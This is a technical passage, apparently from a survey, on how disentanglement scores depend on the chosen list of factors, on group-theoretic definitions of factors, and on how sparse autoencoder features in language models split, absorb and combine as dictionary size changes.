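A different model might store the corner in one coordinate with four values and the shape in another. Under the coarse list, every score is 1. Under the fine list, the corner coordinate carries 1 bit about horizontal position and 1 bit about vertical position, while the shape coordinate carries none about either, so MIG stays at 1. But the corner coordinate is equally useful for two of the three factors, which reduces its disentanglement to 1 − log₃2 = 0.37. The corner coordinate has two-thirds of the total importance and the shape coordinate still scores 1, so the overall disentanglement score is 0.58.

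| Code | Factor list | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coordinates | Horizontal, vertical, shape | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three coordinates | Corner, shape | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Two coordinates | Horizontal, vertical, shape | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Two coordinates | Corner, shape | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MIG and completeness fall when the list of factors is coarser than the code, and disentanglement falls when the list is finer. Both lists describe the same eight images without error, so whoever chooses the list can make either model look better.

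MCC has a further problem with the coarse list, because a correlation requires a number for each corner and the result depends on the order in which the corners are numbered. If they are numbered from 0 to 3, the correlation between a corner's number and whichever coordinate it correlates with more strongly is 0.89 in some orders and 0.45 in others.

The two-coordinate case also occurs in trained models. *FAVAE* (2019) describes a dataset of simulated reaching movements whose factors include the goal and the direction and degree of curvature. With a large β, all the information about the factors could gather in one coordinate, and MIG became large. The researchers excluded such models, which requires checking for them.

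Lists can also leave factors out. When Chen and colleagues scored models on dSprites, they listed size, rotation and the two position coordinates, and treated the three shapes as noise. Their scores therefore don't directly test whether a model separates shape from size.

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) tests the same sequence models against two lists of factors. The coarse list has two factors, whatever stays constant in a sequence and whatever changes. The fine list divides these into factors such as hair colour, skin tone and type of movement. The tests swap part of one sequence's code into another and check whether only the intended factor changes. On the coarse list, a method called SKD and a modified version of it, SSM-SKD, effectively tied, averaging 0.87 and 0.86. On the fine list, SKD averaged 0.69 and SSM-SKD 0.79, so the coarse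 results alone would have given no reason to prefer the modified version. SKD also came last of six methods on the benchmark's version of DCI disentanglement.

Barami and colleagues also generated a list of factors automatically for videos of people talking. They had a vision-language model describe the differences between pairs of samples, had a language model group the descriptions into factors, and discarded the rare factors. On 100 samples, the resulting labels matched human labels 100% of the time for sex but only 63% of the time for shirt colour. Automatic lists make it possible to score models on unlabelled data, but the granularity of the factors then depends on how the language model groups the descriptions and on the cut-off for rarity.

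### When scores mislead despite an agreed list

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores without training any encoders. They drew factor values at random, usually 1,000 samples of five factors, and used known formulas to calculate codes from them. They therefore knew in advance whether a code kept the factors separate, mixed them or ignored them, and could attribute any wrong score to the measure or to sampling error.

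Correlated factors can make MCC too high. Suppose two factors with variance 1 have a correlation of ρ, and each coordinate contains one factor plus a fraction ε of the other. The correlation between each factor and its own coordinate is then

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, the same mixing gives an MCC of 0.89 if the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. In the experiments, mixed codes scored as high as 0.97. Correlation can also lower MCC, depending on the mixture. For the rotated coordinates u and v, a correlation of 0.8 between x and y lowers it from 0.71 to 0.63. DCI disentanglement dropped to nearly 0 for even moderate mixing. That is reasonable if the aim is one factor per coordinate, but it makes a code that preserves every factor hard to tell from noise.

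Metrics can also mis-score a representation that is missing factors. The researchers started with ten independent factors and built codes that kept some perfectly and dropped the rest. MCC was 1 even when only one factor was left, because their version averages only over the pairs of factors and coordinates it can match. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors dropped. DCI disentanglement also fell in the experiment. The researchers derive that it should instead approach 1 with unlimited data, because factors that no coordinate can predict would then carry no weight.

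Dropping a factor loses no information if the other factors determine it. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1 after the code dropped it. But when a factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance in the resistor circuit, every score penalised the code for dropping it. In principle, a flexible enough probe with enough data could learn V = IR, so for R² the problem seems to be more with the probes than with the measure. Redundant factors can also lower the score of a perfect code. If one factor is the cube of another, decision trees can predict either factor from either coordinate, so both coordinates appear to hold two factors.

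When a code has more coordinates than there are factors, its scores can be too low or too high. Some codes spread a factor over several coordinates, for example by storing an angle as its sine and cosine, so no single coordinate is enough to recover it. For these codes, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. For codes in which every coordinate mixed all the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten. Someone comparing models of different sizes could mistake this rise for better separation of the factors.

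MCC can even be high for pure noise, because it searches for the best match among many coordinates and some will correlate with a factor by chance. With half as many coordinates as samples, and as many coordinates as factors, random codes scored 0.83. R² stayed close to 0. Joshi and colleagues call MCC unreliable once the number of coordinates m exceeds a tenth of the number of samples n, but their own approximate lower limit for the score of a random code doesn't depend on this ratio alone:

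√(2 ln m / n)

At a ratio of 0.5 coordinates per sample, this gives 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples, but 0.08 for 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples. For a language model's 4,096 coordinates and 500 samples, it gives 0.18, even though the ratio is about 8. The limit is also too low in small samples, as the observed 0.83 shows. The other recommendation, to score a random code of the same size on the same number of samples, is therefore safer than any fixed threshold.

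R² was the most reliable score in these tests, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it when factors are correlated. But it can't replace the other scores, because it doesn't detect linear mixing of the factors.

### Ease of reading and size

Two codes can contain the same information but differ in how hard it is to extract. Eastwood and colleagues therefore added two scores to DCI. The first, explicitness, comes from training a series of probes of increasing capacity, such as deeper and deeper decision trees, and plotting the error of each. If A is the area between this curve and the lowest error that the code allows,

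E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)]

where κ₁ and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_b is the error of a trivial guess and ℓ* is the best possible error. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows. The second score, size, is the number of factors divided by the number of coordinates.

Together, the scores show what kind of recovery a model has achieved. If the simplest probe is linear, and informativeness and explicitness are both 1, the code matches the factors up to an invertible linear map. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, and there are as many coordinates as factors, the code matches the factors up to order and a separate transformation of each factor. If explicitness is also 1, the code matches them up to order and sign. The last two results also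 require a measure of importance that is zero only when the probe does not use the coordinate at all. Some popular measures, including the one Eastwood and colleagues used for their neural-network probes, may not meet this requirement.

The scores were tested on photographs of a robot arm, each labelled with the values of seven factors. The first row of the table is for a code made by mixing the true labels linearly.

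| Code | Probe | Disentanglement | Completeness | Explicitness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels | Neural network | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mixed labels | Random forest | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| β-VAE | Neural network | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| β-VAE | Random forest | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.7 |
| Raw pixels | Neural network | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| Raw pixels | Random forest | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.001 |

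A linear probe can read the mixed labels perfectly, but decision trees need extra depth, so how easy a representation is to read depends on the probe. The last row shows that disentanglement scores can be misleading, since the unprocessed image gets 0.84, about twice the β-VAE's score. The trees can probably find separate pixels for each factor among the thousands available. The size score at least reflects this large number of values.

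Explicitness also predicted how useful a representation was for later tasks. Across 30 autoencoders and VAEs, its correlation with average performance on 14 such tasks was 0.96 when the probes were neural networks and 0.88 when they were random forests. With neural-network probes, disentanglement and completeness had much weaker correlations with performance. The strong result for explicitness is partly expected, because the researchers made all 14 tasks from the true factors and solved them with simple probes, which is close to what explicitness measures. It doesn't show how well explicitness would predict performance on a task that needs information beyond those factors.

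### Known concepts inside language models

Interpretability researchers use the same scores to check methods for finding concepts inside trained language models. One such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. An SAE feature is one of these directions together with the rule for when it is active. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar and labelled them for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

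Subject area has four values with no natural order, the same problem as with the numbered corners, so the researchers gave each value its own yes-or-no variable before calculating MCC. Probes trained with labels scored clearly higher than SAEs until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. The DCI scores helped explain the SAEs' lower MCC. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high, but completeness was low, which means that most features responded to one concept while each concept was spread over many features.

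A coarse list of concepts can produce this pattern by itself. If subject area counts as one concept, a model with a separate feature for each subject will have low completeness, as the three-coordinate model did for corners. But the list can't be the whole explanation here, because probe accuracy generally levelled off only at about ten features, and no concept had more than four values.

The researchers then tested whether the features could control the concepts. For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated with it best, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept. They defined selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes to other concepts. Mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the type of SAE, the language model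 and the correlation in the training data. At 0.25, the changes to other concepts add up to four times the intended change.

Mueller and colleagues had expected much better control because the disentanglement scores were high. Control fell short because each feature affected several concepts. Interference between features doesn't explain the result, since changing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason is that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output, as Dana Arad and colleagues found earlier. If so, the label-based scores may accurately measure what the features respond to but poorly predict what changing them will do. Four concepts in artificial sentences are also too few to show how often this happens in ordinary text.

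### Using a score once the list is fixed

A score can test a claim of identifiability if it stays the same under the changes to the latent factors that the claim allows. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC to check a result about individual variables and R² to check a weaker result about recovering a subspace. Checking the weaker result with MCC would have made it look like a failure even where it held.

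When the list of factors, the sample size and the allowed changes are all stated, researchers can also use scores to rank models trained on the same data and to identify what kind of fault a model has. Comparing scores between papers that used different lists means little. A low score is worth recalculating with neighbouring factors merged or split, since a large improvement would suggest that the model divides the data differently from the list.

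Which list to use depends on the purpose, as with the resistor circuit. The fine list, which favours the three-coordinate model, suits separate sliders for horizontal and vertical position. The coarse list, which favours the two-coordinate model, suits a single menu of corners.

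## Position, colour and rotation: how large a single factor should be

Disentanglement scores take a list of factors as given, so we can't use them to decide whether a dot's position should count as one factor or two. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, looked for an answer in the ways a scene can change. In their example, a single object on a grid can step left, right, up or down, and can change colour by stepping around a circle of hues. If it steps off one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge.

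### Factors as separate groups of changes

The changes in this world form a group in the mathematical sense: any two in succession make another change in the set, and each has an inverse that undoes it. The group also splits into a direct product,

G = G_x × G_y × G_c

which means that every change combines one horizontal shift, one vertical shift and one shift of hue, and that the order of the three makes no difference.

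Let f(w) be the code for a state w of the world. The code is disentangled with respect to this product if it meets two conditions. First, each change g to the world has a counterpart in the code, so that changing the scene and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the code:

f(g·w) = g·f(w)

Second, the code divides into blocks, and each subgroup changes only its own block. A block can have any number of coordinates and any axes.

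This definition does not fix the size of the position factor. The same group can also be written as the product G_p × G_c, where G_p contains every change of position. A code that mixes the horizontal and vertical directions within one position block is disentangled with respect to this coarser product but entangled with respect to the finer one. Higgins and colleagues see this as a benefit, because different tasks may need different divisions.

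### Changes that have to stay together

The definition is stricter about how small a factor can be. Changes to different factors must commute, meaning that their order can't matter, but turns about different axes in three dimensions generally don't commute. Suppose an arrow points straight up, along the z axis. A quarter turn about the x axis lays it along the y axis, and a quarter turn about y then leaves it there. If the turn about y comes first, the arrow ends up along the x axis instead. Turns about the three axes therefore can't be three separate factors, and the group of all rotations can't be split into a direct product in any other way. Orientation must be a single factor with several coordinates. It can still be separate from colour, since turning an object and repainting it commute.

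Whether orientation can be separated from position depends on the point of rotation. If an object turns about its own centre, turning and moving it in either order gives the same result. But the order matters when the whole picture turns about its middle. A dot that starts in the middle ends up on the right if the picture turns before the dot moves right, but above or below the middle if the dot moves right before the picture makes a quarter turn.

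Colour may or may not divide into smaller factors, depending on how it changes. In *Disentangled Representation Learning through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery*, Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri (2026) used a moving disc whose red, green and blue values an agent could rearrange in any order. Swapping red with green and then green with blue gives a different colour from making the same swaps in reverse order. The six possible rearrangements form a group that doesn't split into smaller independent groups, so colour is a single factor. If the agent could instead adjust each value separately, the same colours would have three factors.

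### Where the decomposition comes from

Even when a group does split, it may split in more than one way. Suppose an object has two possible positions, left and right, and two colours, red and blue. One pair of factors is position and colour. Another comes from the actions "move" and "move and recolour", which also commute and generate the whole group. The matching code stores the object's colour in the first coordinate and whether it is either left-red or right-blue in the second. Moving the object changes only the second coordinate, and moving and recolouring it changes only the first. Both this code and the one that stores position and colour meet the definition.

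Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group can split into parts that mix colour with position. They call the division into position and colour natural, assume that a useful division is given, and suggest that an agent could discover one by acting on the world. According to *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020), there was no general algorithm at the time for factorising non-commuting groups without supervision.

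For this, a learner needs transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the image that follows. In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) proved that still images are not enough, because two worlds can produce the same set of images even if the same changes act differently in each. For instance, a "next colour" action might lead from red to green to blue in one world and from red to blue to green in another.

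Transitions still don't determine every division into factors, as an example from Dang-Nhu and colleagues shows. One agent lives on a grid two cells wide and three high, with wrap-around edges, and can step across or up. Another lives on a ring of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, and can jump two cells or three. A jump of three switches between odd and even numbers but keeps the remainder after division by 3. A jump of two changes that remainder but keeps odd numbers odd and even numbers even. The two jumps therefore behave exactly like the two steps on the grid, so the agents can't tell which world they are in, even though the grid seems to have two position factors and the ring only one.

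A ring splits like this only if its length is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 2 and 3. Higgins and colleagues suggest that any composite length may do, and give a ring of four as their example. But a ring of four doesn't split, because a single step around it must be repeated four times to get back to the start, whereas in a product of two rings of two, making any change twice undoes it.

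Dang-Nhu and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with a rule about the available actions. Two actions belong to the same factor if one equals the other combined with a single available action repeated some number of times. A step right is a step left followed by two steps right, so left and right belong together. No such combination turns a step right into a change of hue. On the ring of six, the rule treats the two jumps as separate factors, so the learner assumes it is on the grid. If the agent could also move one cell at a time, the rule would link that step to both jumps, because a jump of three is a jump of two plus one step. Position would then be a single factor. The number of factors the method finds therefore depends on the actions available to the agent.

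To apply the rule, they first train a VAE that learns a matrix for each action. Multiplying an image's code by the matrix predicts the code of the next image. They then compare the matrices to group the actions, and train a second VAE in which each group can change only its own coordinates. They prove that the grouping is correct if the learner sees every transition in a finite world, every image reveals the full state, each action affects only one factor, and the rule holds. They call the one-factor condition strong. When the conditions held, the method found the intended groups in every run. It also found them consistently when many transitions were missing, as long as the data contained at least two randomly chosen actions for each state.

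The division also helped with prediction. The researchers trained networks on images of two objects side by side, using only transitions in which the right-hand object was the one that could turn. On kinds of transition absent from training, the undivided code's error rose from 0.000067 to 0.05, while the divided code's error stayed at 0.000062. This is a good reason to prefer a code that separates the agent's actions, but an agent with different actions might do better with another division.

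### Why one rotation needs several coordinates

A factor may need more coordinates than it has directions of change. One angle describes the orientation of an object turning in a flat picture, but that angle must jump somewhere during a full turn. Zhou, Barnes and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that orientations just either side of zero are almost identical, yet their angles are close to 0° and 360°. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) avoids the jump by placing the angles on a circle.

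Hue has the same problem. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, trained β-VAEs with one coordinate on data in which only hue varied. Every model had at least one "scar", a place where similar hues received codes that were far apart, and most had two, although one would have been enough. The researchers recovered a smooth loop by combining the information from 50 of these models in a code with two coordinates.

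Zhou and colleagues show that any representation of three-dimensional rotations is discontinuous if it has four or fewer coordinates, even though three numbers are enough to specify an orientation. Five coordinates are enough for a continuous representation. Their simpler version uses six, the first two columns of the 3 × 3 rotation matrix, and calculates the third column from them. When they trained networks to reproduce rotations, the discontinuous formats had average errors up to 14 times as large as those of the continuous ones, and some individual errors exceeded 170°.

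A code also needs extra coordinates if every change is to act linearly, by multiplying the code by a fixed matrix. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that two position coordinates are too few for this on a grid with wrap-around edges and N cells per side. Four are enough if each direction gets a sine and a cosine, so that one step turns the corresponding pair by 360/N degrees. A VAE trained on still images used only two of its four available coordinates. These described position correctly but lost the wrap-around. Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, found more generally that standard VAEs don't usually learn such linear codes without a change to their training objective.

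Such codes score poorly on the mutual information gap, which is designed for one coordinate per factor. Dang-Nhu and colleagues report low scores on it for all the symmetry-based methods in most of their tests, even where scores on other measures were nearly perfect.

Adding coordinates doesn't help with symmetric images. *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) starts with images of three pixels in a row, which can shift sideways and wrap around. Most images have three shifted versions, so the block for position needs three different values. An entirely black image has only one version, and the encoder can't give one image three values.

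Almost symmetric images are also a problem. If an equilateral triangle has a tiny mark on one corner, turning it by 120° barely changes the picture, but the orientation block has to change by a third of a turn, so the encoder's output must jump. Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that no continuous encoder can put the changes of a finite group in a separate block for every possible image, but the theorem may not apply to a dataset without symmetric images. In their experiments, VAEs mostly separated rotation from shape when every image showed a handwritten 4, but failed when the images included all ten digits. A network trained with the correct angles also failed on many of 2,000 simple shapes.

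Another approach represents a factor as an operation on the code rather than a block of coordinates. The operation for rotation may change every coordinate, as long as applying it to an image's code gives the same result as rotating the image and encoding it again. Operations for different factors needn't commute. Under this definition, a factor doesn't have a size in coordinates.

### Groups of coordinates inside a VAE

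VAEs that learn from still images have no actions to group. Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, instead set the size of the blocks in advance and measured how well models with different sizes fit the data. Earlier VAE variants penalise total correlation, or dependence among all the coordinates. Chen and colleagues divide the coordinates into groups of equal size and penalise

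KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ₖ q(zₖ))

where zₖ now stands for all the coordinates in group k. This is zero when the groups are independent of one another, however strongly the coordinates within a group depend on each other. Suppose two jointly normal coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 and are independent of the rest. They add 0.51 to the total correlation, or 5.1 to the penalty if β = 10. If they belong to the same group, they add nothing.

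With 12 coordinates, the group size can be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6. It can't be 12, because a single group would leave nothing to penalise. Size 1 gives the ordinary penalty. The researchers define "disentangling granularity" as the group size divided by the largest size allowed, so here it ranges from 1/6 to 1.

Groups of equal size suit some scenes badly. For example, a dot's horizontal position may need one coordinate while its colour needs three. The penalty also allows coordinates within a group to depend on each other but doesn't require them to, so a group of two could hold the sine and cosine of an angle, or two unrelated factors such as horizontal position and brightness. The group size limits how many coordinates can depend on each other without penalty, but it doesn't measure the size of any factor.

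Chen and colleagues trained more than 100,000 models on five image datasets, with 6 to 20 coordinates, five levels of network capacity, and β set to 2, 5 or 10. For each capacity, they found the granularity with the best evidence lower bound (ELBO), a standard measure of fit that an ordinary VAE maximises. On every dataset, small networks did best with large groups, medium networks with smaller groups, and the largest networks with large groups again. A higher β favoured larger groups at every capacity.

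The researchers suggest that a small network can't fit a complete feature into one coordinate, so it benefits from spreading the feature over several, while a medium network needs only one. A large network learns features so complex that they need the more flexible joint distribution of a group of coordinates. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and don't test it separately. Each curve also covers only five levels of capacity.

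The grouped models had a better ELBO than models with the ordinary penalty, except in some settings on dSprites. Part of this advantage is expected, because β gives the penalty more weight than it has in the ELBO, and grouping removes some of that penalty.

The best group size fell and then rose as the network's capacity increased, even though the images stayed the same. This V is evidence against treating the best size as a fact about the images. Fit can therefore help in choosing a group size for a particular network and penalty, but it can't show that position is one factor, because a model with independent horizontal and vertical coordinates can generate exactly the same images as a model with a single position block.

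Grouping also raised the mutual information gap, especially in larger networks, although the scores varied more than those of other VAEs. In the main comparison, the researchers treated 16 coordinates in pairs as eight latent variables, which changes the unit of scoring as well as the model. When groups were large and capacity was high, some coordinates ended up with almost no entropy and carried no useful information. Chen and colleagues argue for more control over how a model divides the data, partly because people disagree about what counts as a separate feature.

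### Pieces that recur across models

Instead of imposing a size, one can train many models and see which pieces of information they keep isolating. Murphy and colleagues did this with sets of 50 models that differed only in their random seeds, each with ten coordinates. They compared every coordinate with every other across the whole set, using

NMI(U, V) = I(U; V) / √(I(U; U′) I(V; V′))

U and V are two coordinates, and U′ is a second noisy reading of U for the same image. The measure is 1 if the coordinates carry the same information about the images and 0 if they share none. Dividing by I(U; U′) prevents a VAE's added noise from lowering the measure for two identical coordinates. A clustering algorithm then found groups of similar coordinates.

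On dSprites, a dataset of flat shapes, 383 of 500 coordinates were informative in β-VAEs with β = 4, but the only noticeable cluster roughly encoded size. With a higher β, fewer coordinates were informative, but separate clusters for horizontal position, vertical position and size appeared across the runs.

The pieces don't always match the labelled factors. The car images are labelled with the car's identity and the two viewing angles. The models repeatedly split identity into the same several parts, and one recurring coordinate combined information from all three labels. In handwritten digits, one cluster captured stroke thickness and another captured only the tail of the digit 2. A score based on the labels would count many of these coordinates as failures, although 50 separate runs produced much the same pieces.

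Such agreement could come from the images or from a bias that all the models share. A comparison of two training methods on photographs of toys suggests that both matter. FactorVAE and DIP-VAE each isolated the lighting, but the other factors they learned matched each other less closely, and DIP-VAE consistently found one that FactorVAE did not.

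## Small and large lists of features in a language model

The VAEs in the previous section had at most 20 coordinates. Researchers who study language models usually use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Mueller and colleagues tested on four known concepts. These researchers work with lists of thousands or even millions of features, and they have to choose the length of a list before they know what will be on it. Changing the length changes which features the list contains as well as how many.

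### How an SAE works

A language model holds a list of numbers x, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In GPT-2 Small, x has 768 coordinates. The SAE's encoder turns x into m feature values, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and m is the dictionary size. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and a feature is active when its value is above zero. Training minimises

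‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. S is often the sum of the feature values. In that case, the columns of W_dec are fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the feature values smaller. Another common design, called TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values for each token.

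The penalty is needed because more than 768 directions can be combined in infinitely many ways to produce the same activation. Researchers hoped that the sparsest combination would also be the meaningful one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer language model and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might identify the model's "true features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) specify that such a list would have to be unique, complete, and made of features that can't be divided further.

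Bricken and colleagues had already found that one of their SAEs had a single feature for base64, a way of encoding arbitrary data as ordinary characters, while a larger SAE had three features in its place, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes plain text. They called this feature splitting. It leaves unclear which features are real. The smaller SAE may have merged three real features because it had too few to represent them separately, or the larger SAE may have combined real features such as "base64" and "digit".

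### Moving features from one SAE to another

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of size by training eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, each with twice as many features as the last, from 768 to 98,304. The average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44, while the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

They then moved features between SAEs of neighbouring sizes, which they call stitching. For each feature in the larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one. If their cosine similarity was below 0.7, they classed the feature as new and added it to the smaller SAE. If it was higher, they replaced the matching features in the smaller SAE with this feature and any others linked to the same ones. They chose 0.7 because adding a feature below that threshold usually reduced the error, while adding one above it usually increased the error by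 duplicating information.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the larger SAE's error rose by 0.29 and the smaller one's by 0.59, so the smaller SAE was missing something. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had found the same pattern in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, where a bigger SAE had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. But the number of new features depends on the cut-off for a close match, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.4 for SAEs on another model, Gemma 2 2B.

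The other 879 features overlapped with old ones. Some were finer versions of a single old feature, like the three kinds of base64. Others were each close to several old features, which is hard to explain if a larger SAE only splits a smaller one's features.

### Einstein in parts

Leask and colleagues therefore asked whether the features of a large SAE are themselves combinations. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one of their SAEs. The second SAE had 2,304 features, with about four active per direction. It split the direction for "Albert Einstein" into parts that responded to science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The parts resembled the features of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2.

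The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. In a matching test, a language model read descriptions of a feature's parts and tried to pick the feature's own description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features, and the unexplained 45% of the variance could easily include something specific to Einstein. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a bigger dictionary contains simpler parts.

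### Three colours and three shapes

Leask and colleagues use an example to show why training would produce combinations. Suppose a network represents three shapes, each of which can be any of three colours. One SAE could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. Another could have nine features, one for each pairing, and a blue square would activate only the "blue square" feature.

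Suppose the network represents a blue square by adding a direction for blue to a perpendicular direction for square, each of length 1. The six-feature SAE has two active features, each with a value of 1, so its values add up to 2. The nine-feature SAE has one active feature, whose direction points halfway between blue and square and whose value is the length of the sum, √2 or about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is 2λ for the six-feature SAE and about 1.41λ for the nine-feature one. A penalty on the number of active features would also favor the nine-feature SAE, because it uses one feature instead of two.

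The nine features do better in this calculation however often blue things are square, even if colour and shape are independent, provided the dictionary has room for them. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would take 20 features to represent colours and shapes separately and 100 to represent every combination, so a small dictionary would have to keep most colours and shapes separate.

Researchers call this feature composition. It complicates the idea of granularity because the list of nine divides the images more finely, but the list of six has simpler parts. The list of six is also safer when the data change. If the training images had included no blue triangles, the list of nine would have no feature for one, while the list of six could combine "blue" and "triangle".

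### Why a dog and a labrador can't both stay on the list

The same saving is possible whenever two features are active together, because the sum of two directions is shorter than their combined lengths unless they point the same way. It matters most when one concept includes another. Suppose an SAE has one feature for dogs and one for labradors, and both are active for every labrador. If training adds the dog direction to the labrador feature, the dog feature can switch off for labradors without any loss of accuracy, and it then means "dog, except labradors". David Chanin and colleagues named this absorption in 2024. If it happens for every breed, the result is splitting, with no general dog feature left.

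*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one that responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

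*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, June 2026) showed that the training objective makes this unavoidable. The proof finds a condition that every pair of features must meet if no small change can lower the loss. The second feature's values are first shifted to have a mean of zero, then scaled so that the lowest is −1. On the inputs where the first feature is off, the range of these rescaled values must include −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two features' directions.

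For two features that switch on independently, the condition is easy to meet. If the second is on, at full strength, for 10% of inputs, its rescaled values are −1 and 9, and it takes both values while the first is off, so every angle is allowed. But when the dog feature is off, the labrador feature is always off too, so its only value is then −1. In that case cos θ must be 1, so the two directions are the same and there is only one feature. Splitting and absorption both avoid this by making the features mutually exclusive.

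The absence of a general dog feature from an SAE is therefore no evidence that the language model lacks one, because the SAE's training objective would have removed it either way. Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of text used in training. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, usually between a broad feature and a narrow one. For example, on French text, a feature for French loan words was active whenever a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" was. The theory assumes an ideal encoder and a penalty on the sum of the values, and the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

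If the dictionary can be any size, one optimal solution gives every data point its own feature, because any input that activates two features could instead have one pointing straight at it, with a smaller penalty. Fewer features are enough if many points lie in the same direction from the constant b_dec, or so close to b_dec that they need no feature. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on points arranged in a cross, and it used only four, one for each arm. Activations in a language model point in a vast number of directions, so an unlimited dictionary would be little more than a list of the activations from the training text.

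A larger penalty on active features can also favour coarser features, even at a fixed dictionary size. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and Jiao, 2026) considers a concept such as fruit when k narrower ones, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together. If each active feature adds a penalty of λ, replacing the k narrow features with one shared feature reduces the penalty by (k − 1)λ but adds an error of kα², where α measures how far each narrow concept differs from the shared direction. The shared feature therefore gives a lower total of penalty and error when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1), or 1.5α² for three fruits.

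### Features that persist, and parents that return

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that features change much less as the dictionary grows than these arguments suggest. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. They counted a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, although two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

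They explain the result with a theory in which real elementary features exist. The theory assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K feature directions from a fixed list. If the features combine freely enough, no other list can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer active features, and any shorter list needs at least 2K active features for some inputs. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the features will recover the most common ones if it has the right number of active features.

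The first of these results makes different assumptions from the example of colours and shapes, which is why the two seem to conflict. In the example, nine features reproduced everything with one active instead of two, but every blue square had exactly the same activation. Peng and colleagues require the strengths of the features to vary separately. If some squares are strongly blue and others faintly blue, a single "blue square" direction can't fit them all. Their SAEs also have a set number of active features, so using fewer has no benefit, whereas in Dorrell's analysis every reduction in activity lowers the penalty. The features an SAE finds in a real model therefore depend a good deal on whether the model's concepts vary in strength independently and on how the SAE enforces sparsity.

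The theory predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting will come back once the dictionary has room for both it and the narrower features it split into. Peng and colleagues tested this with the first letters of words. The table shows how often the best feature for "starts with a" was active on words with four different beginnings.

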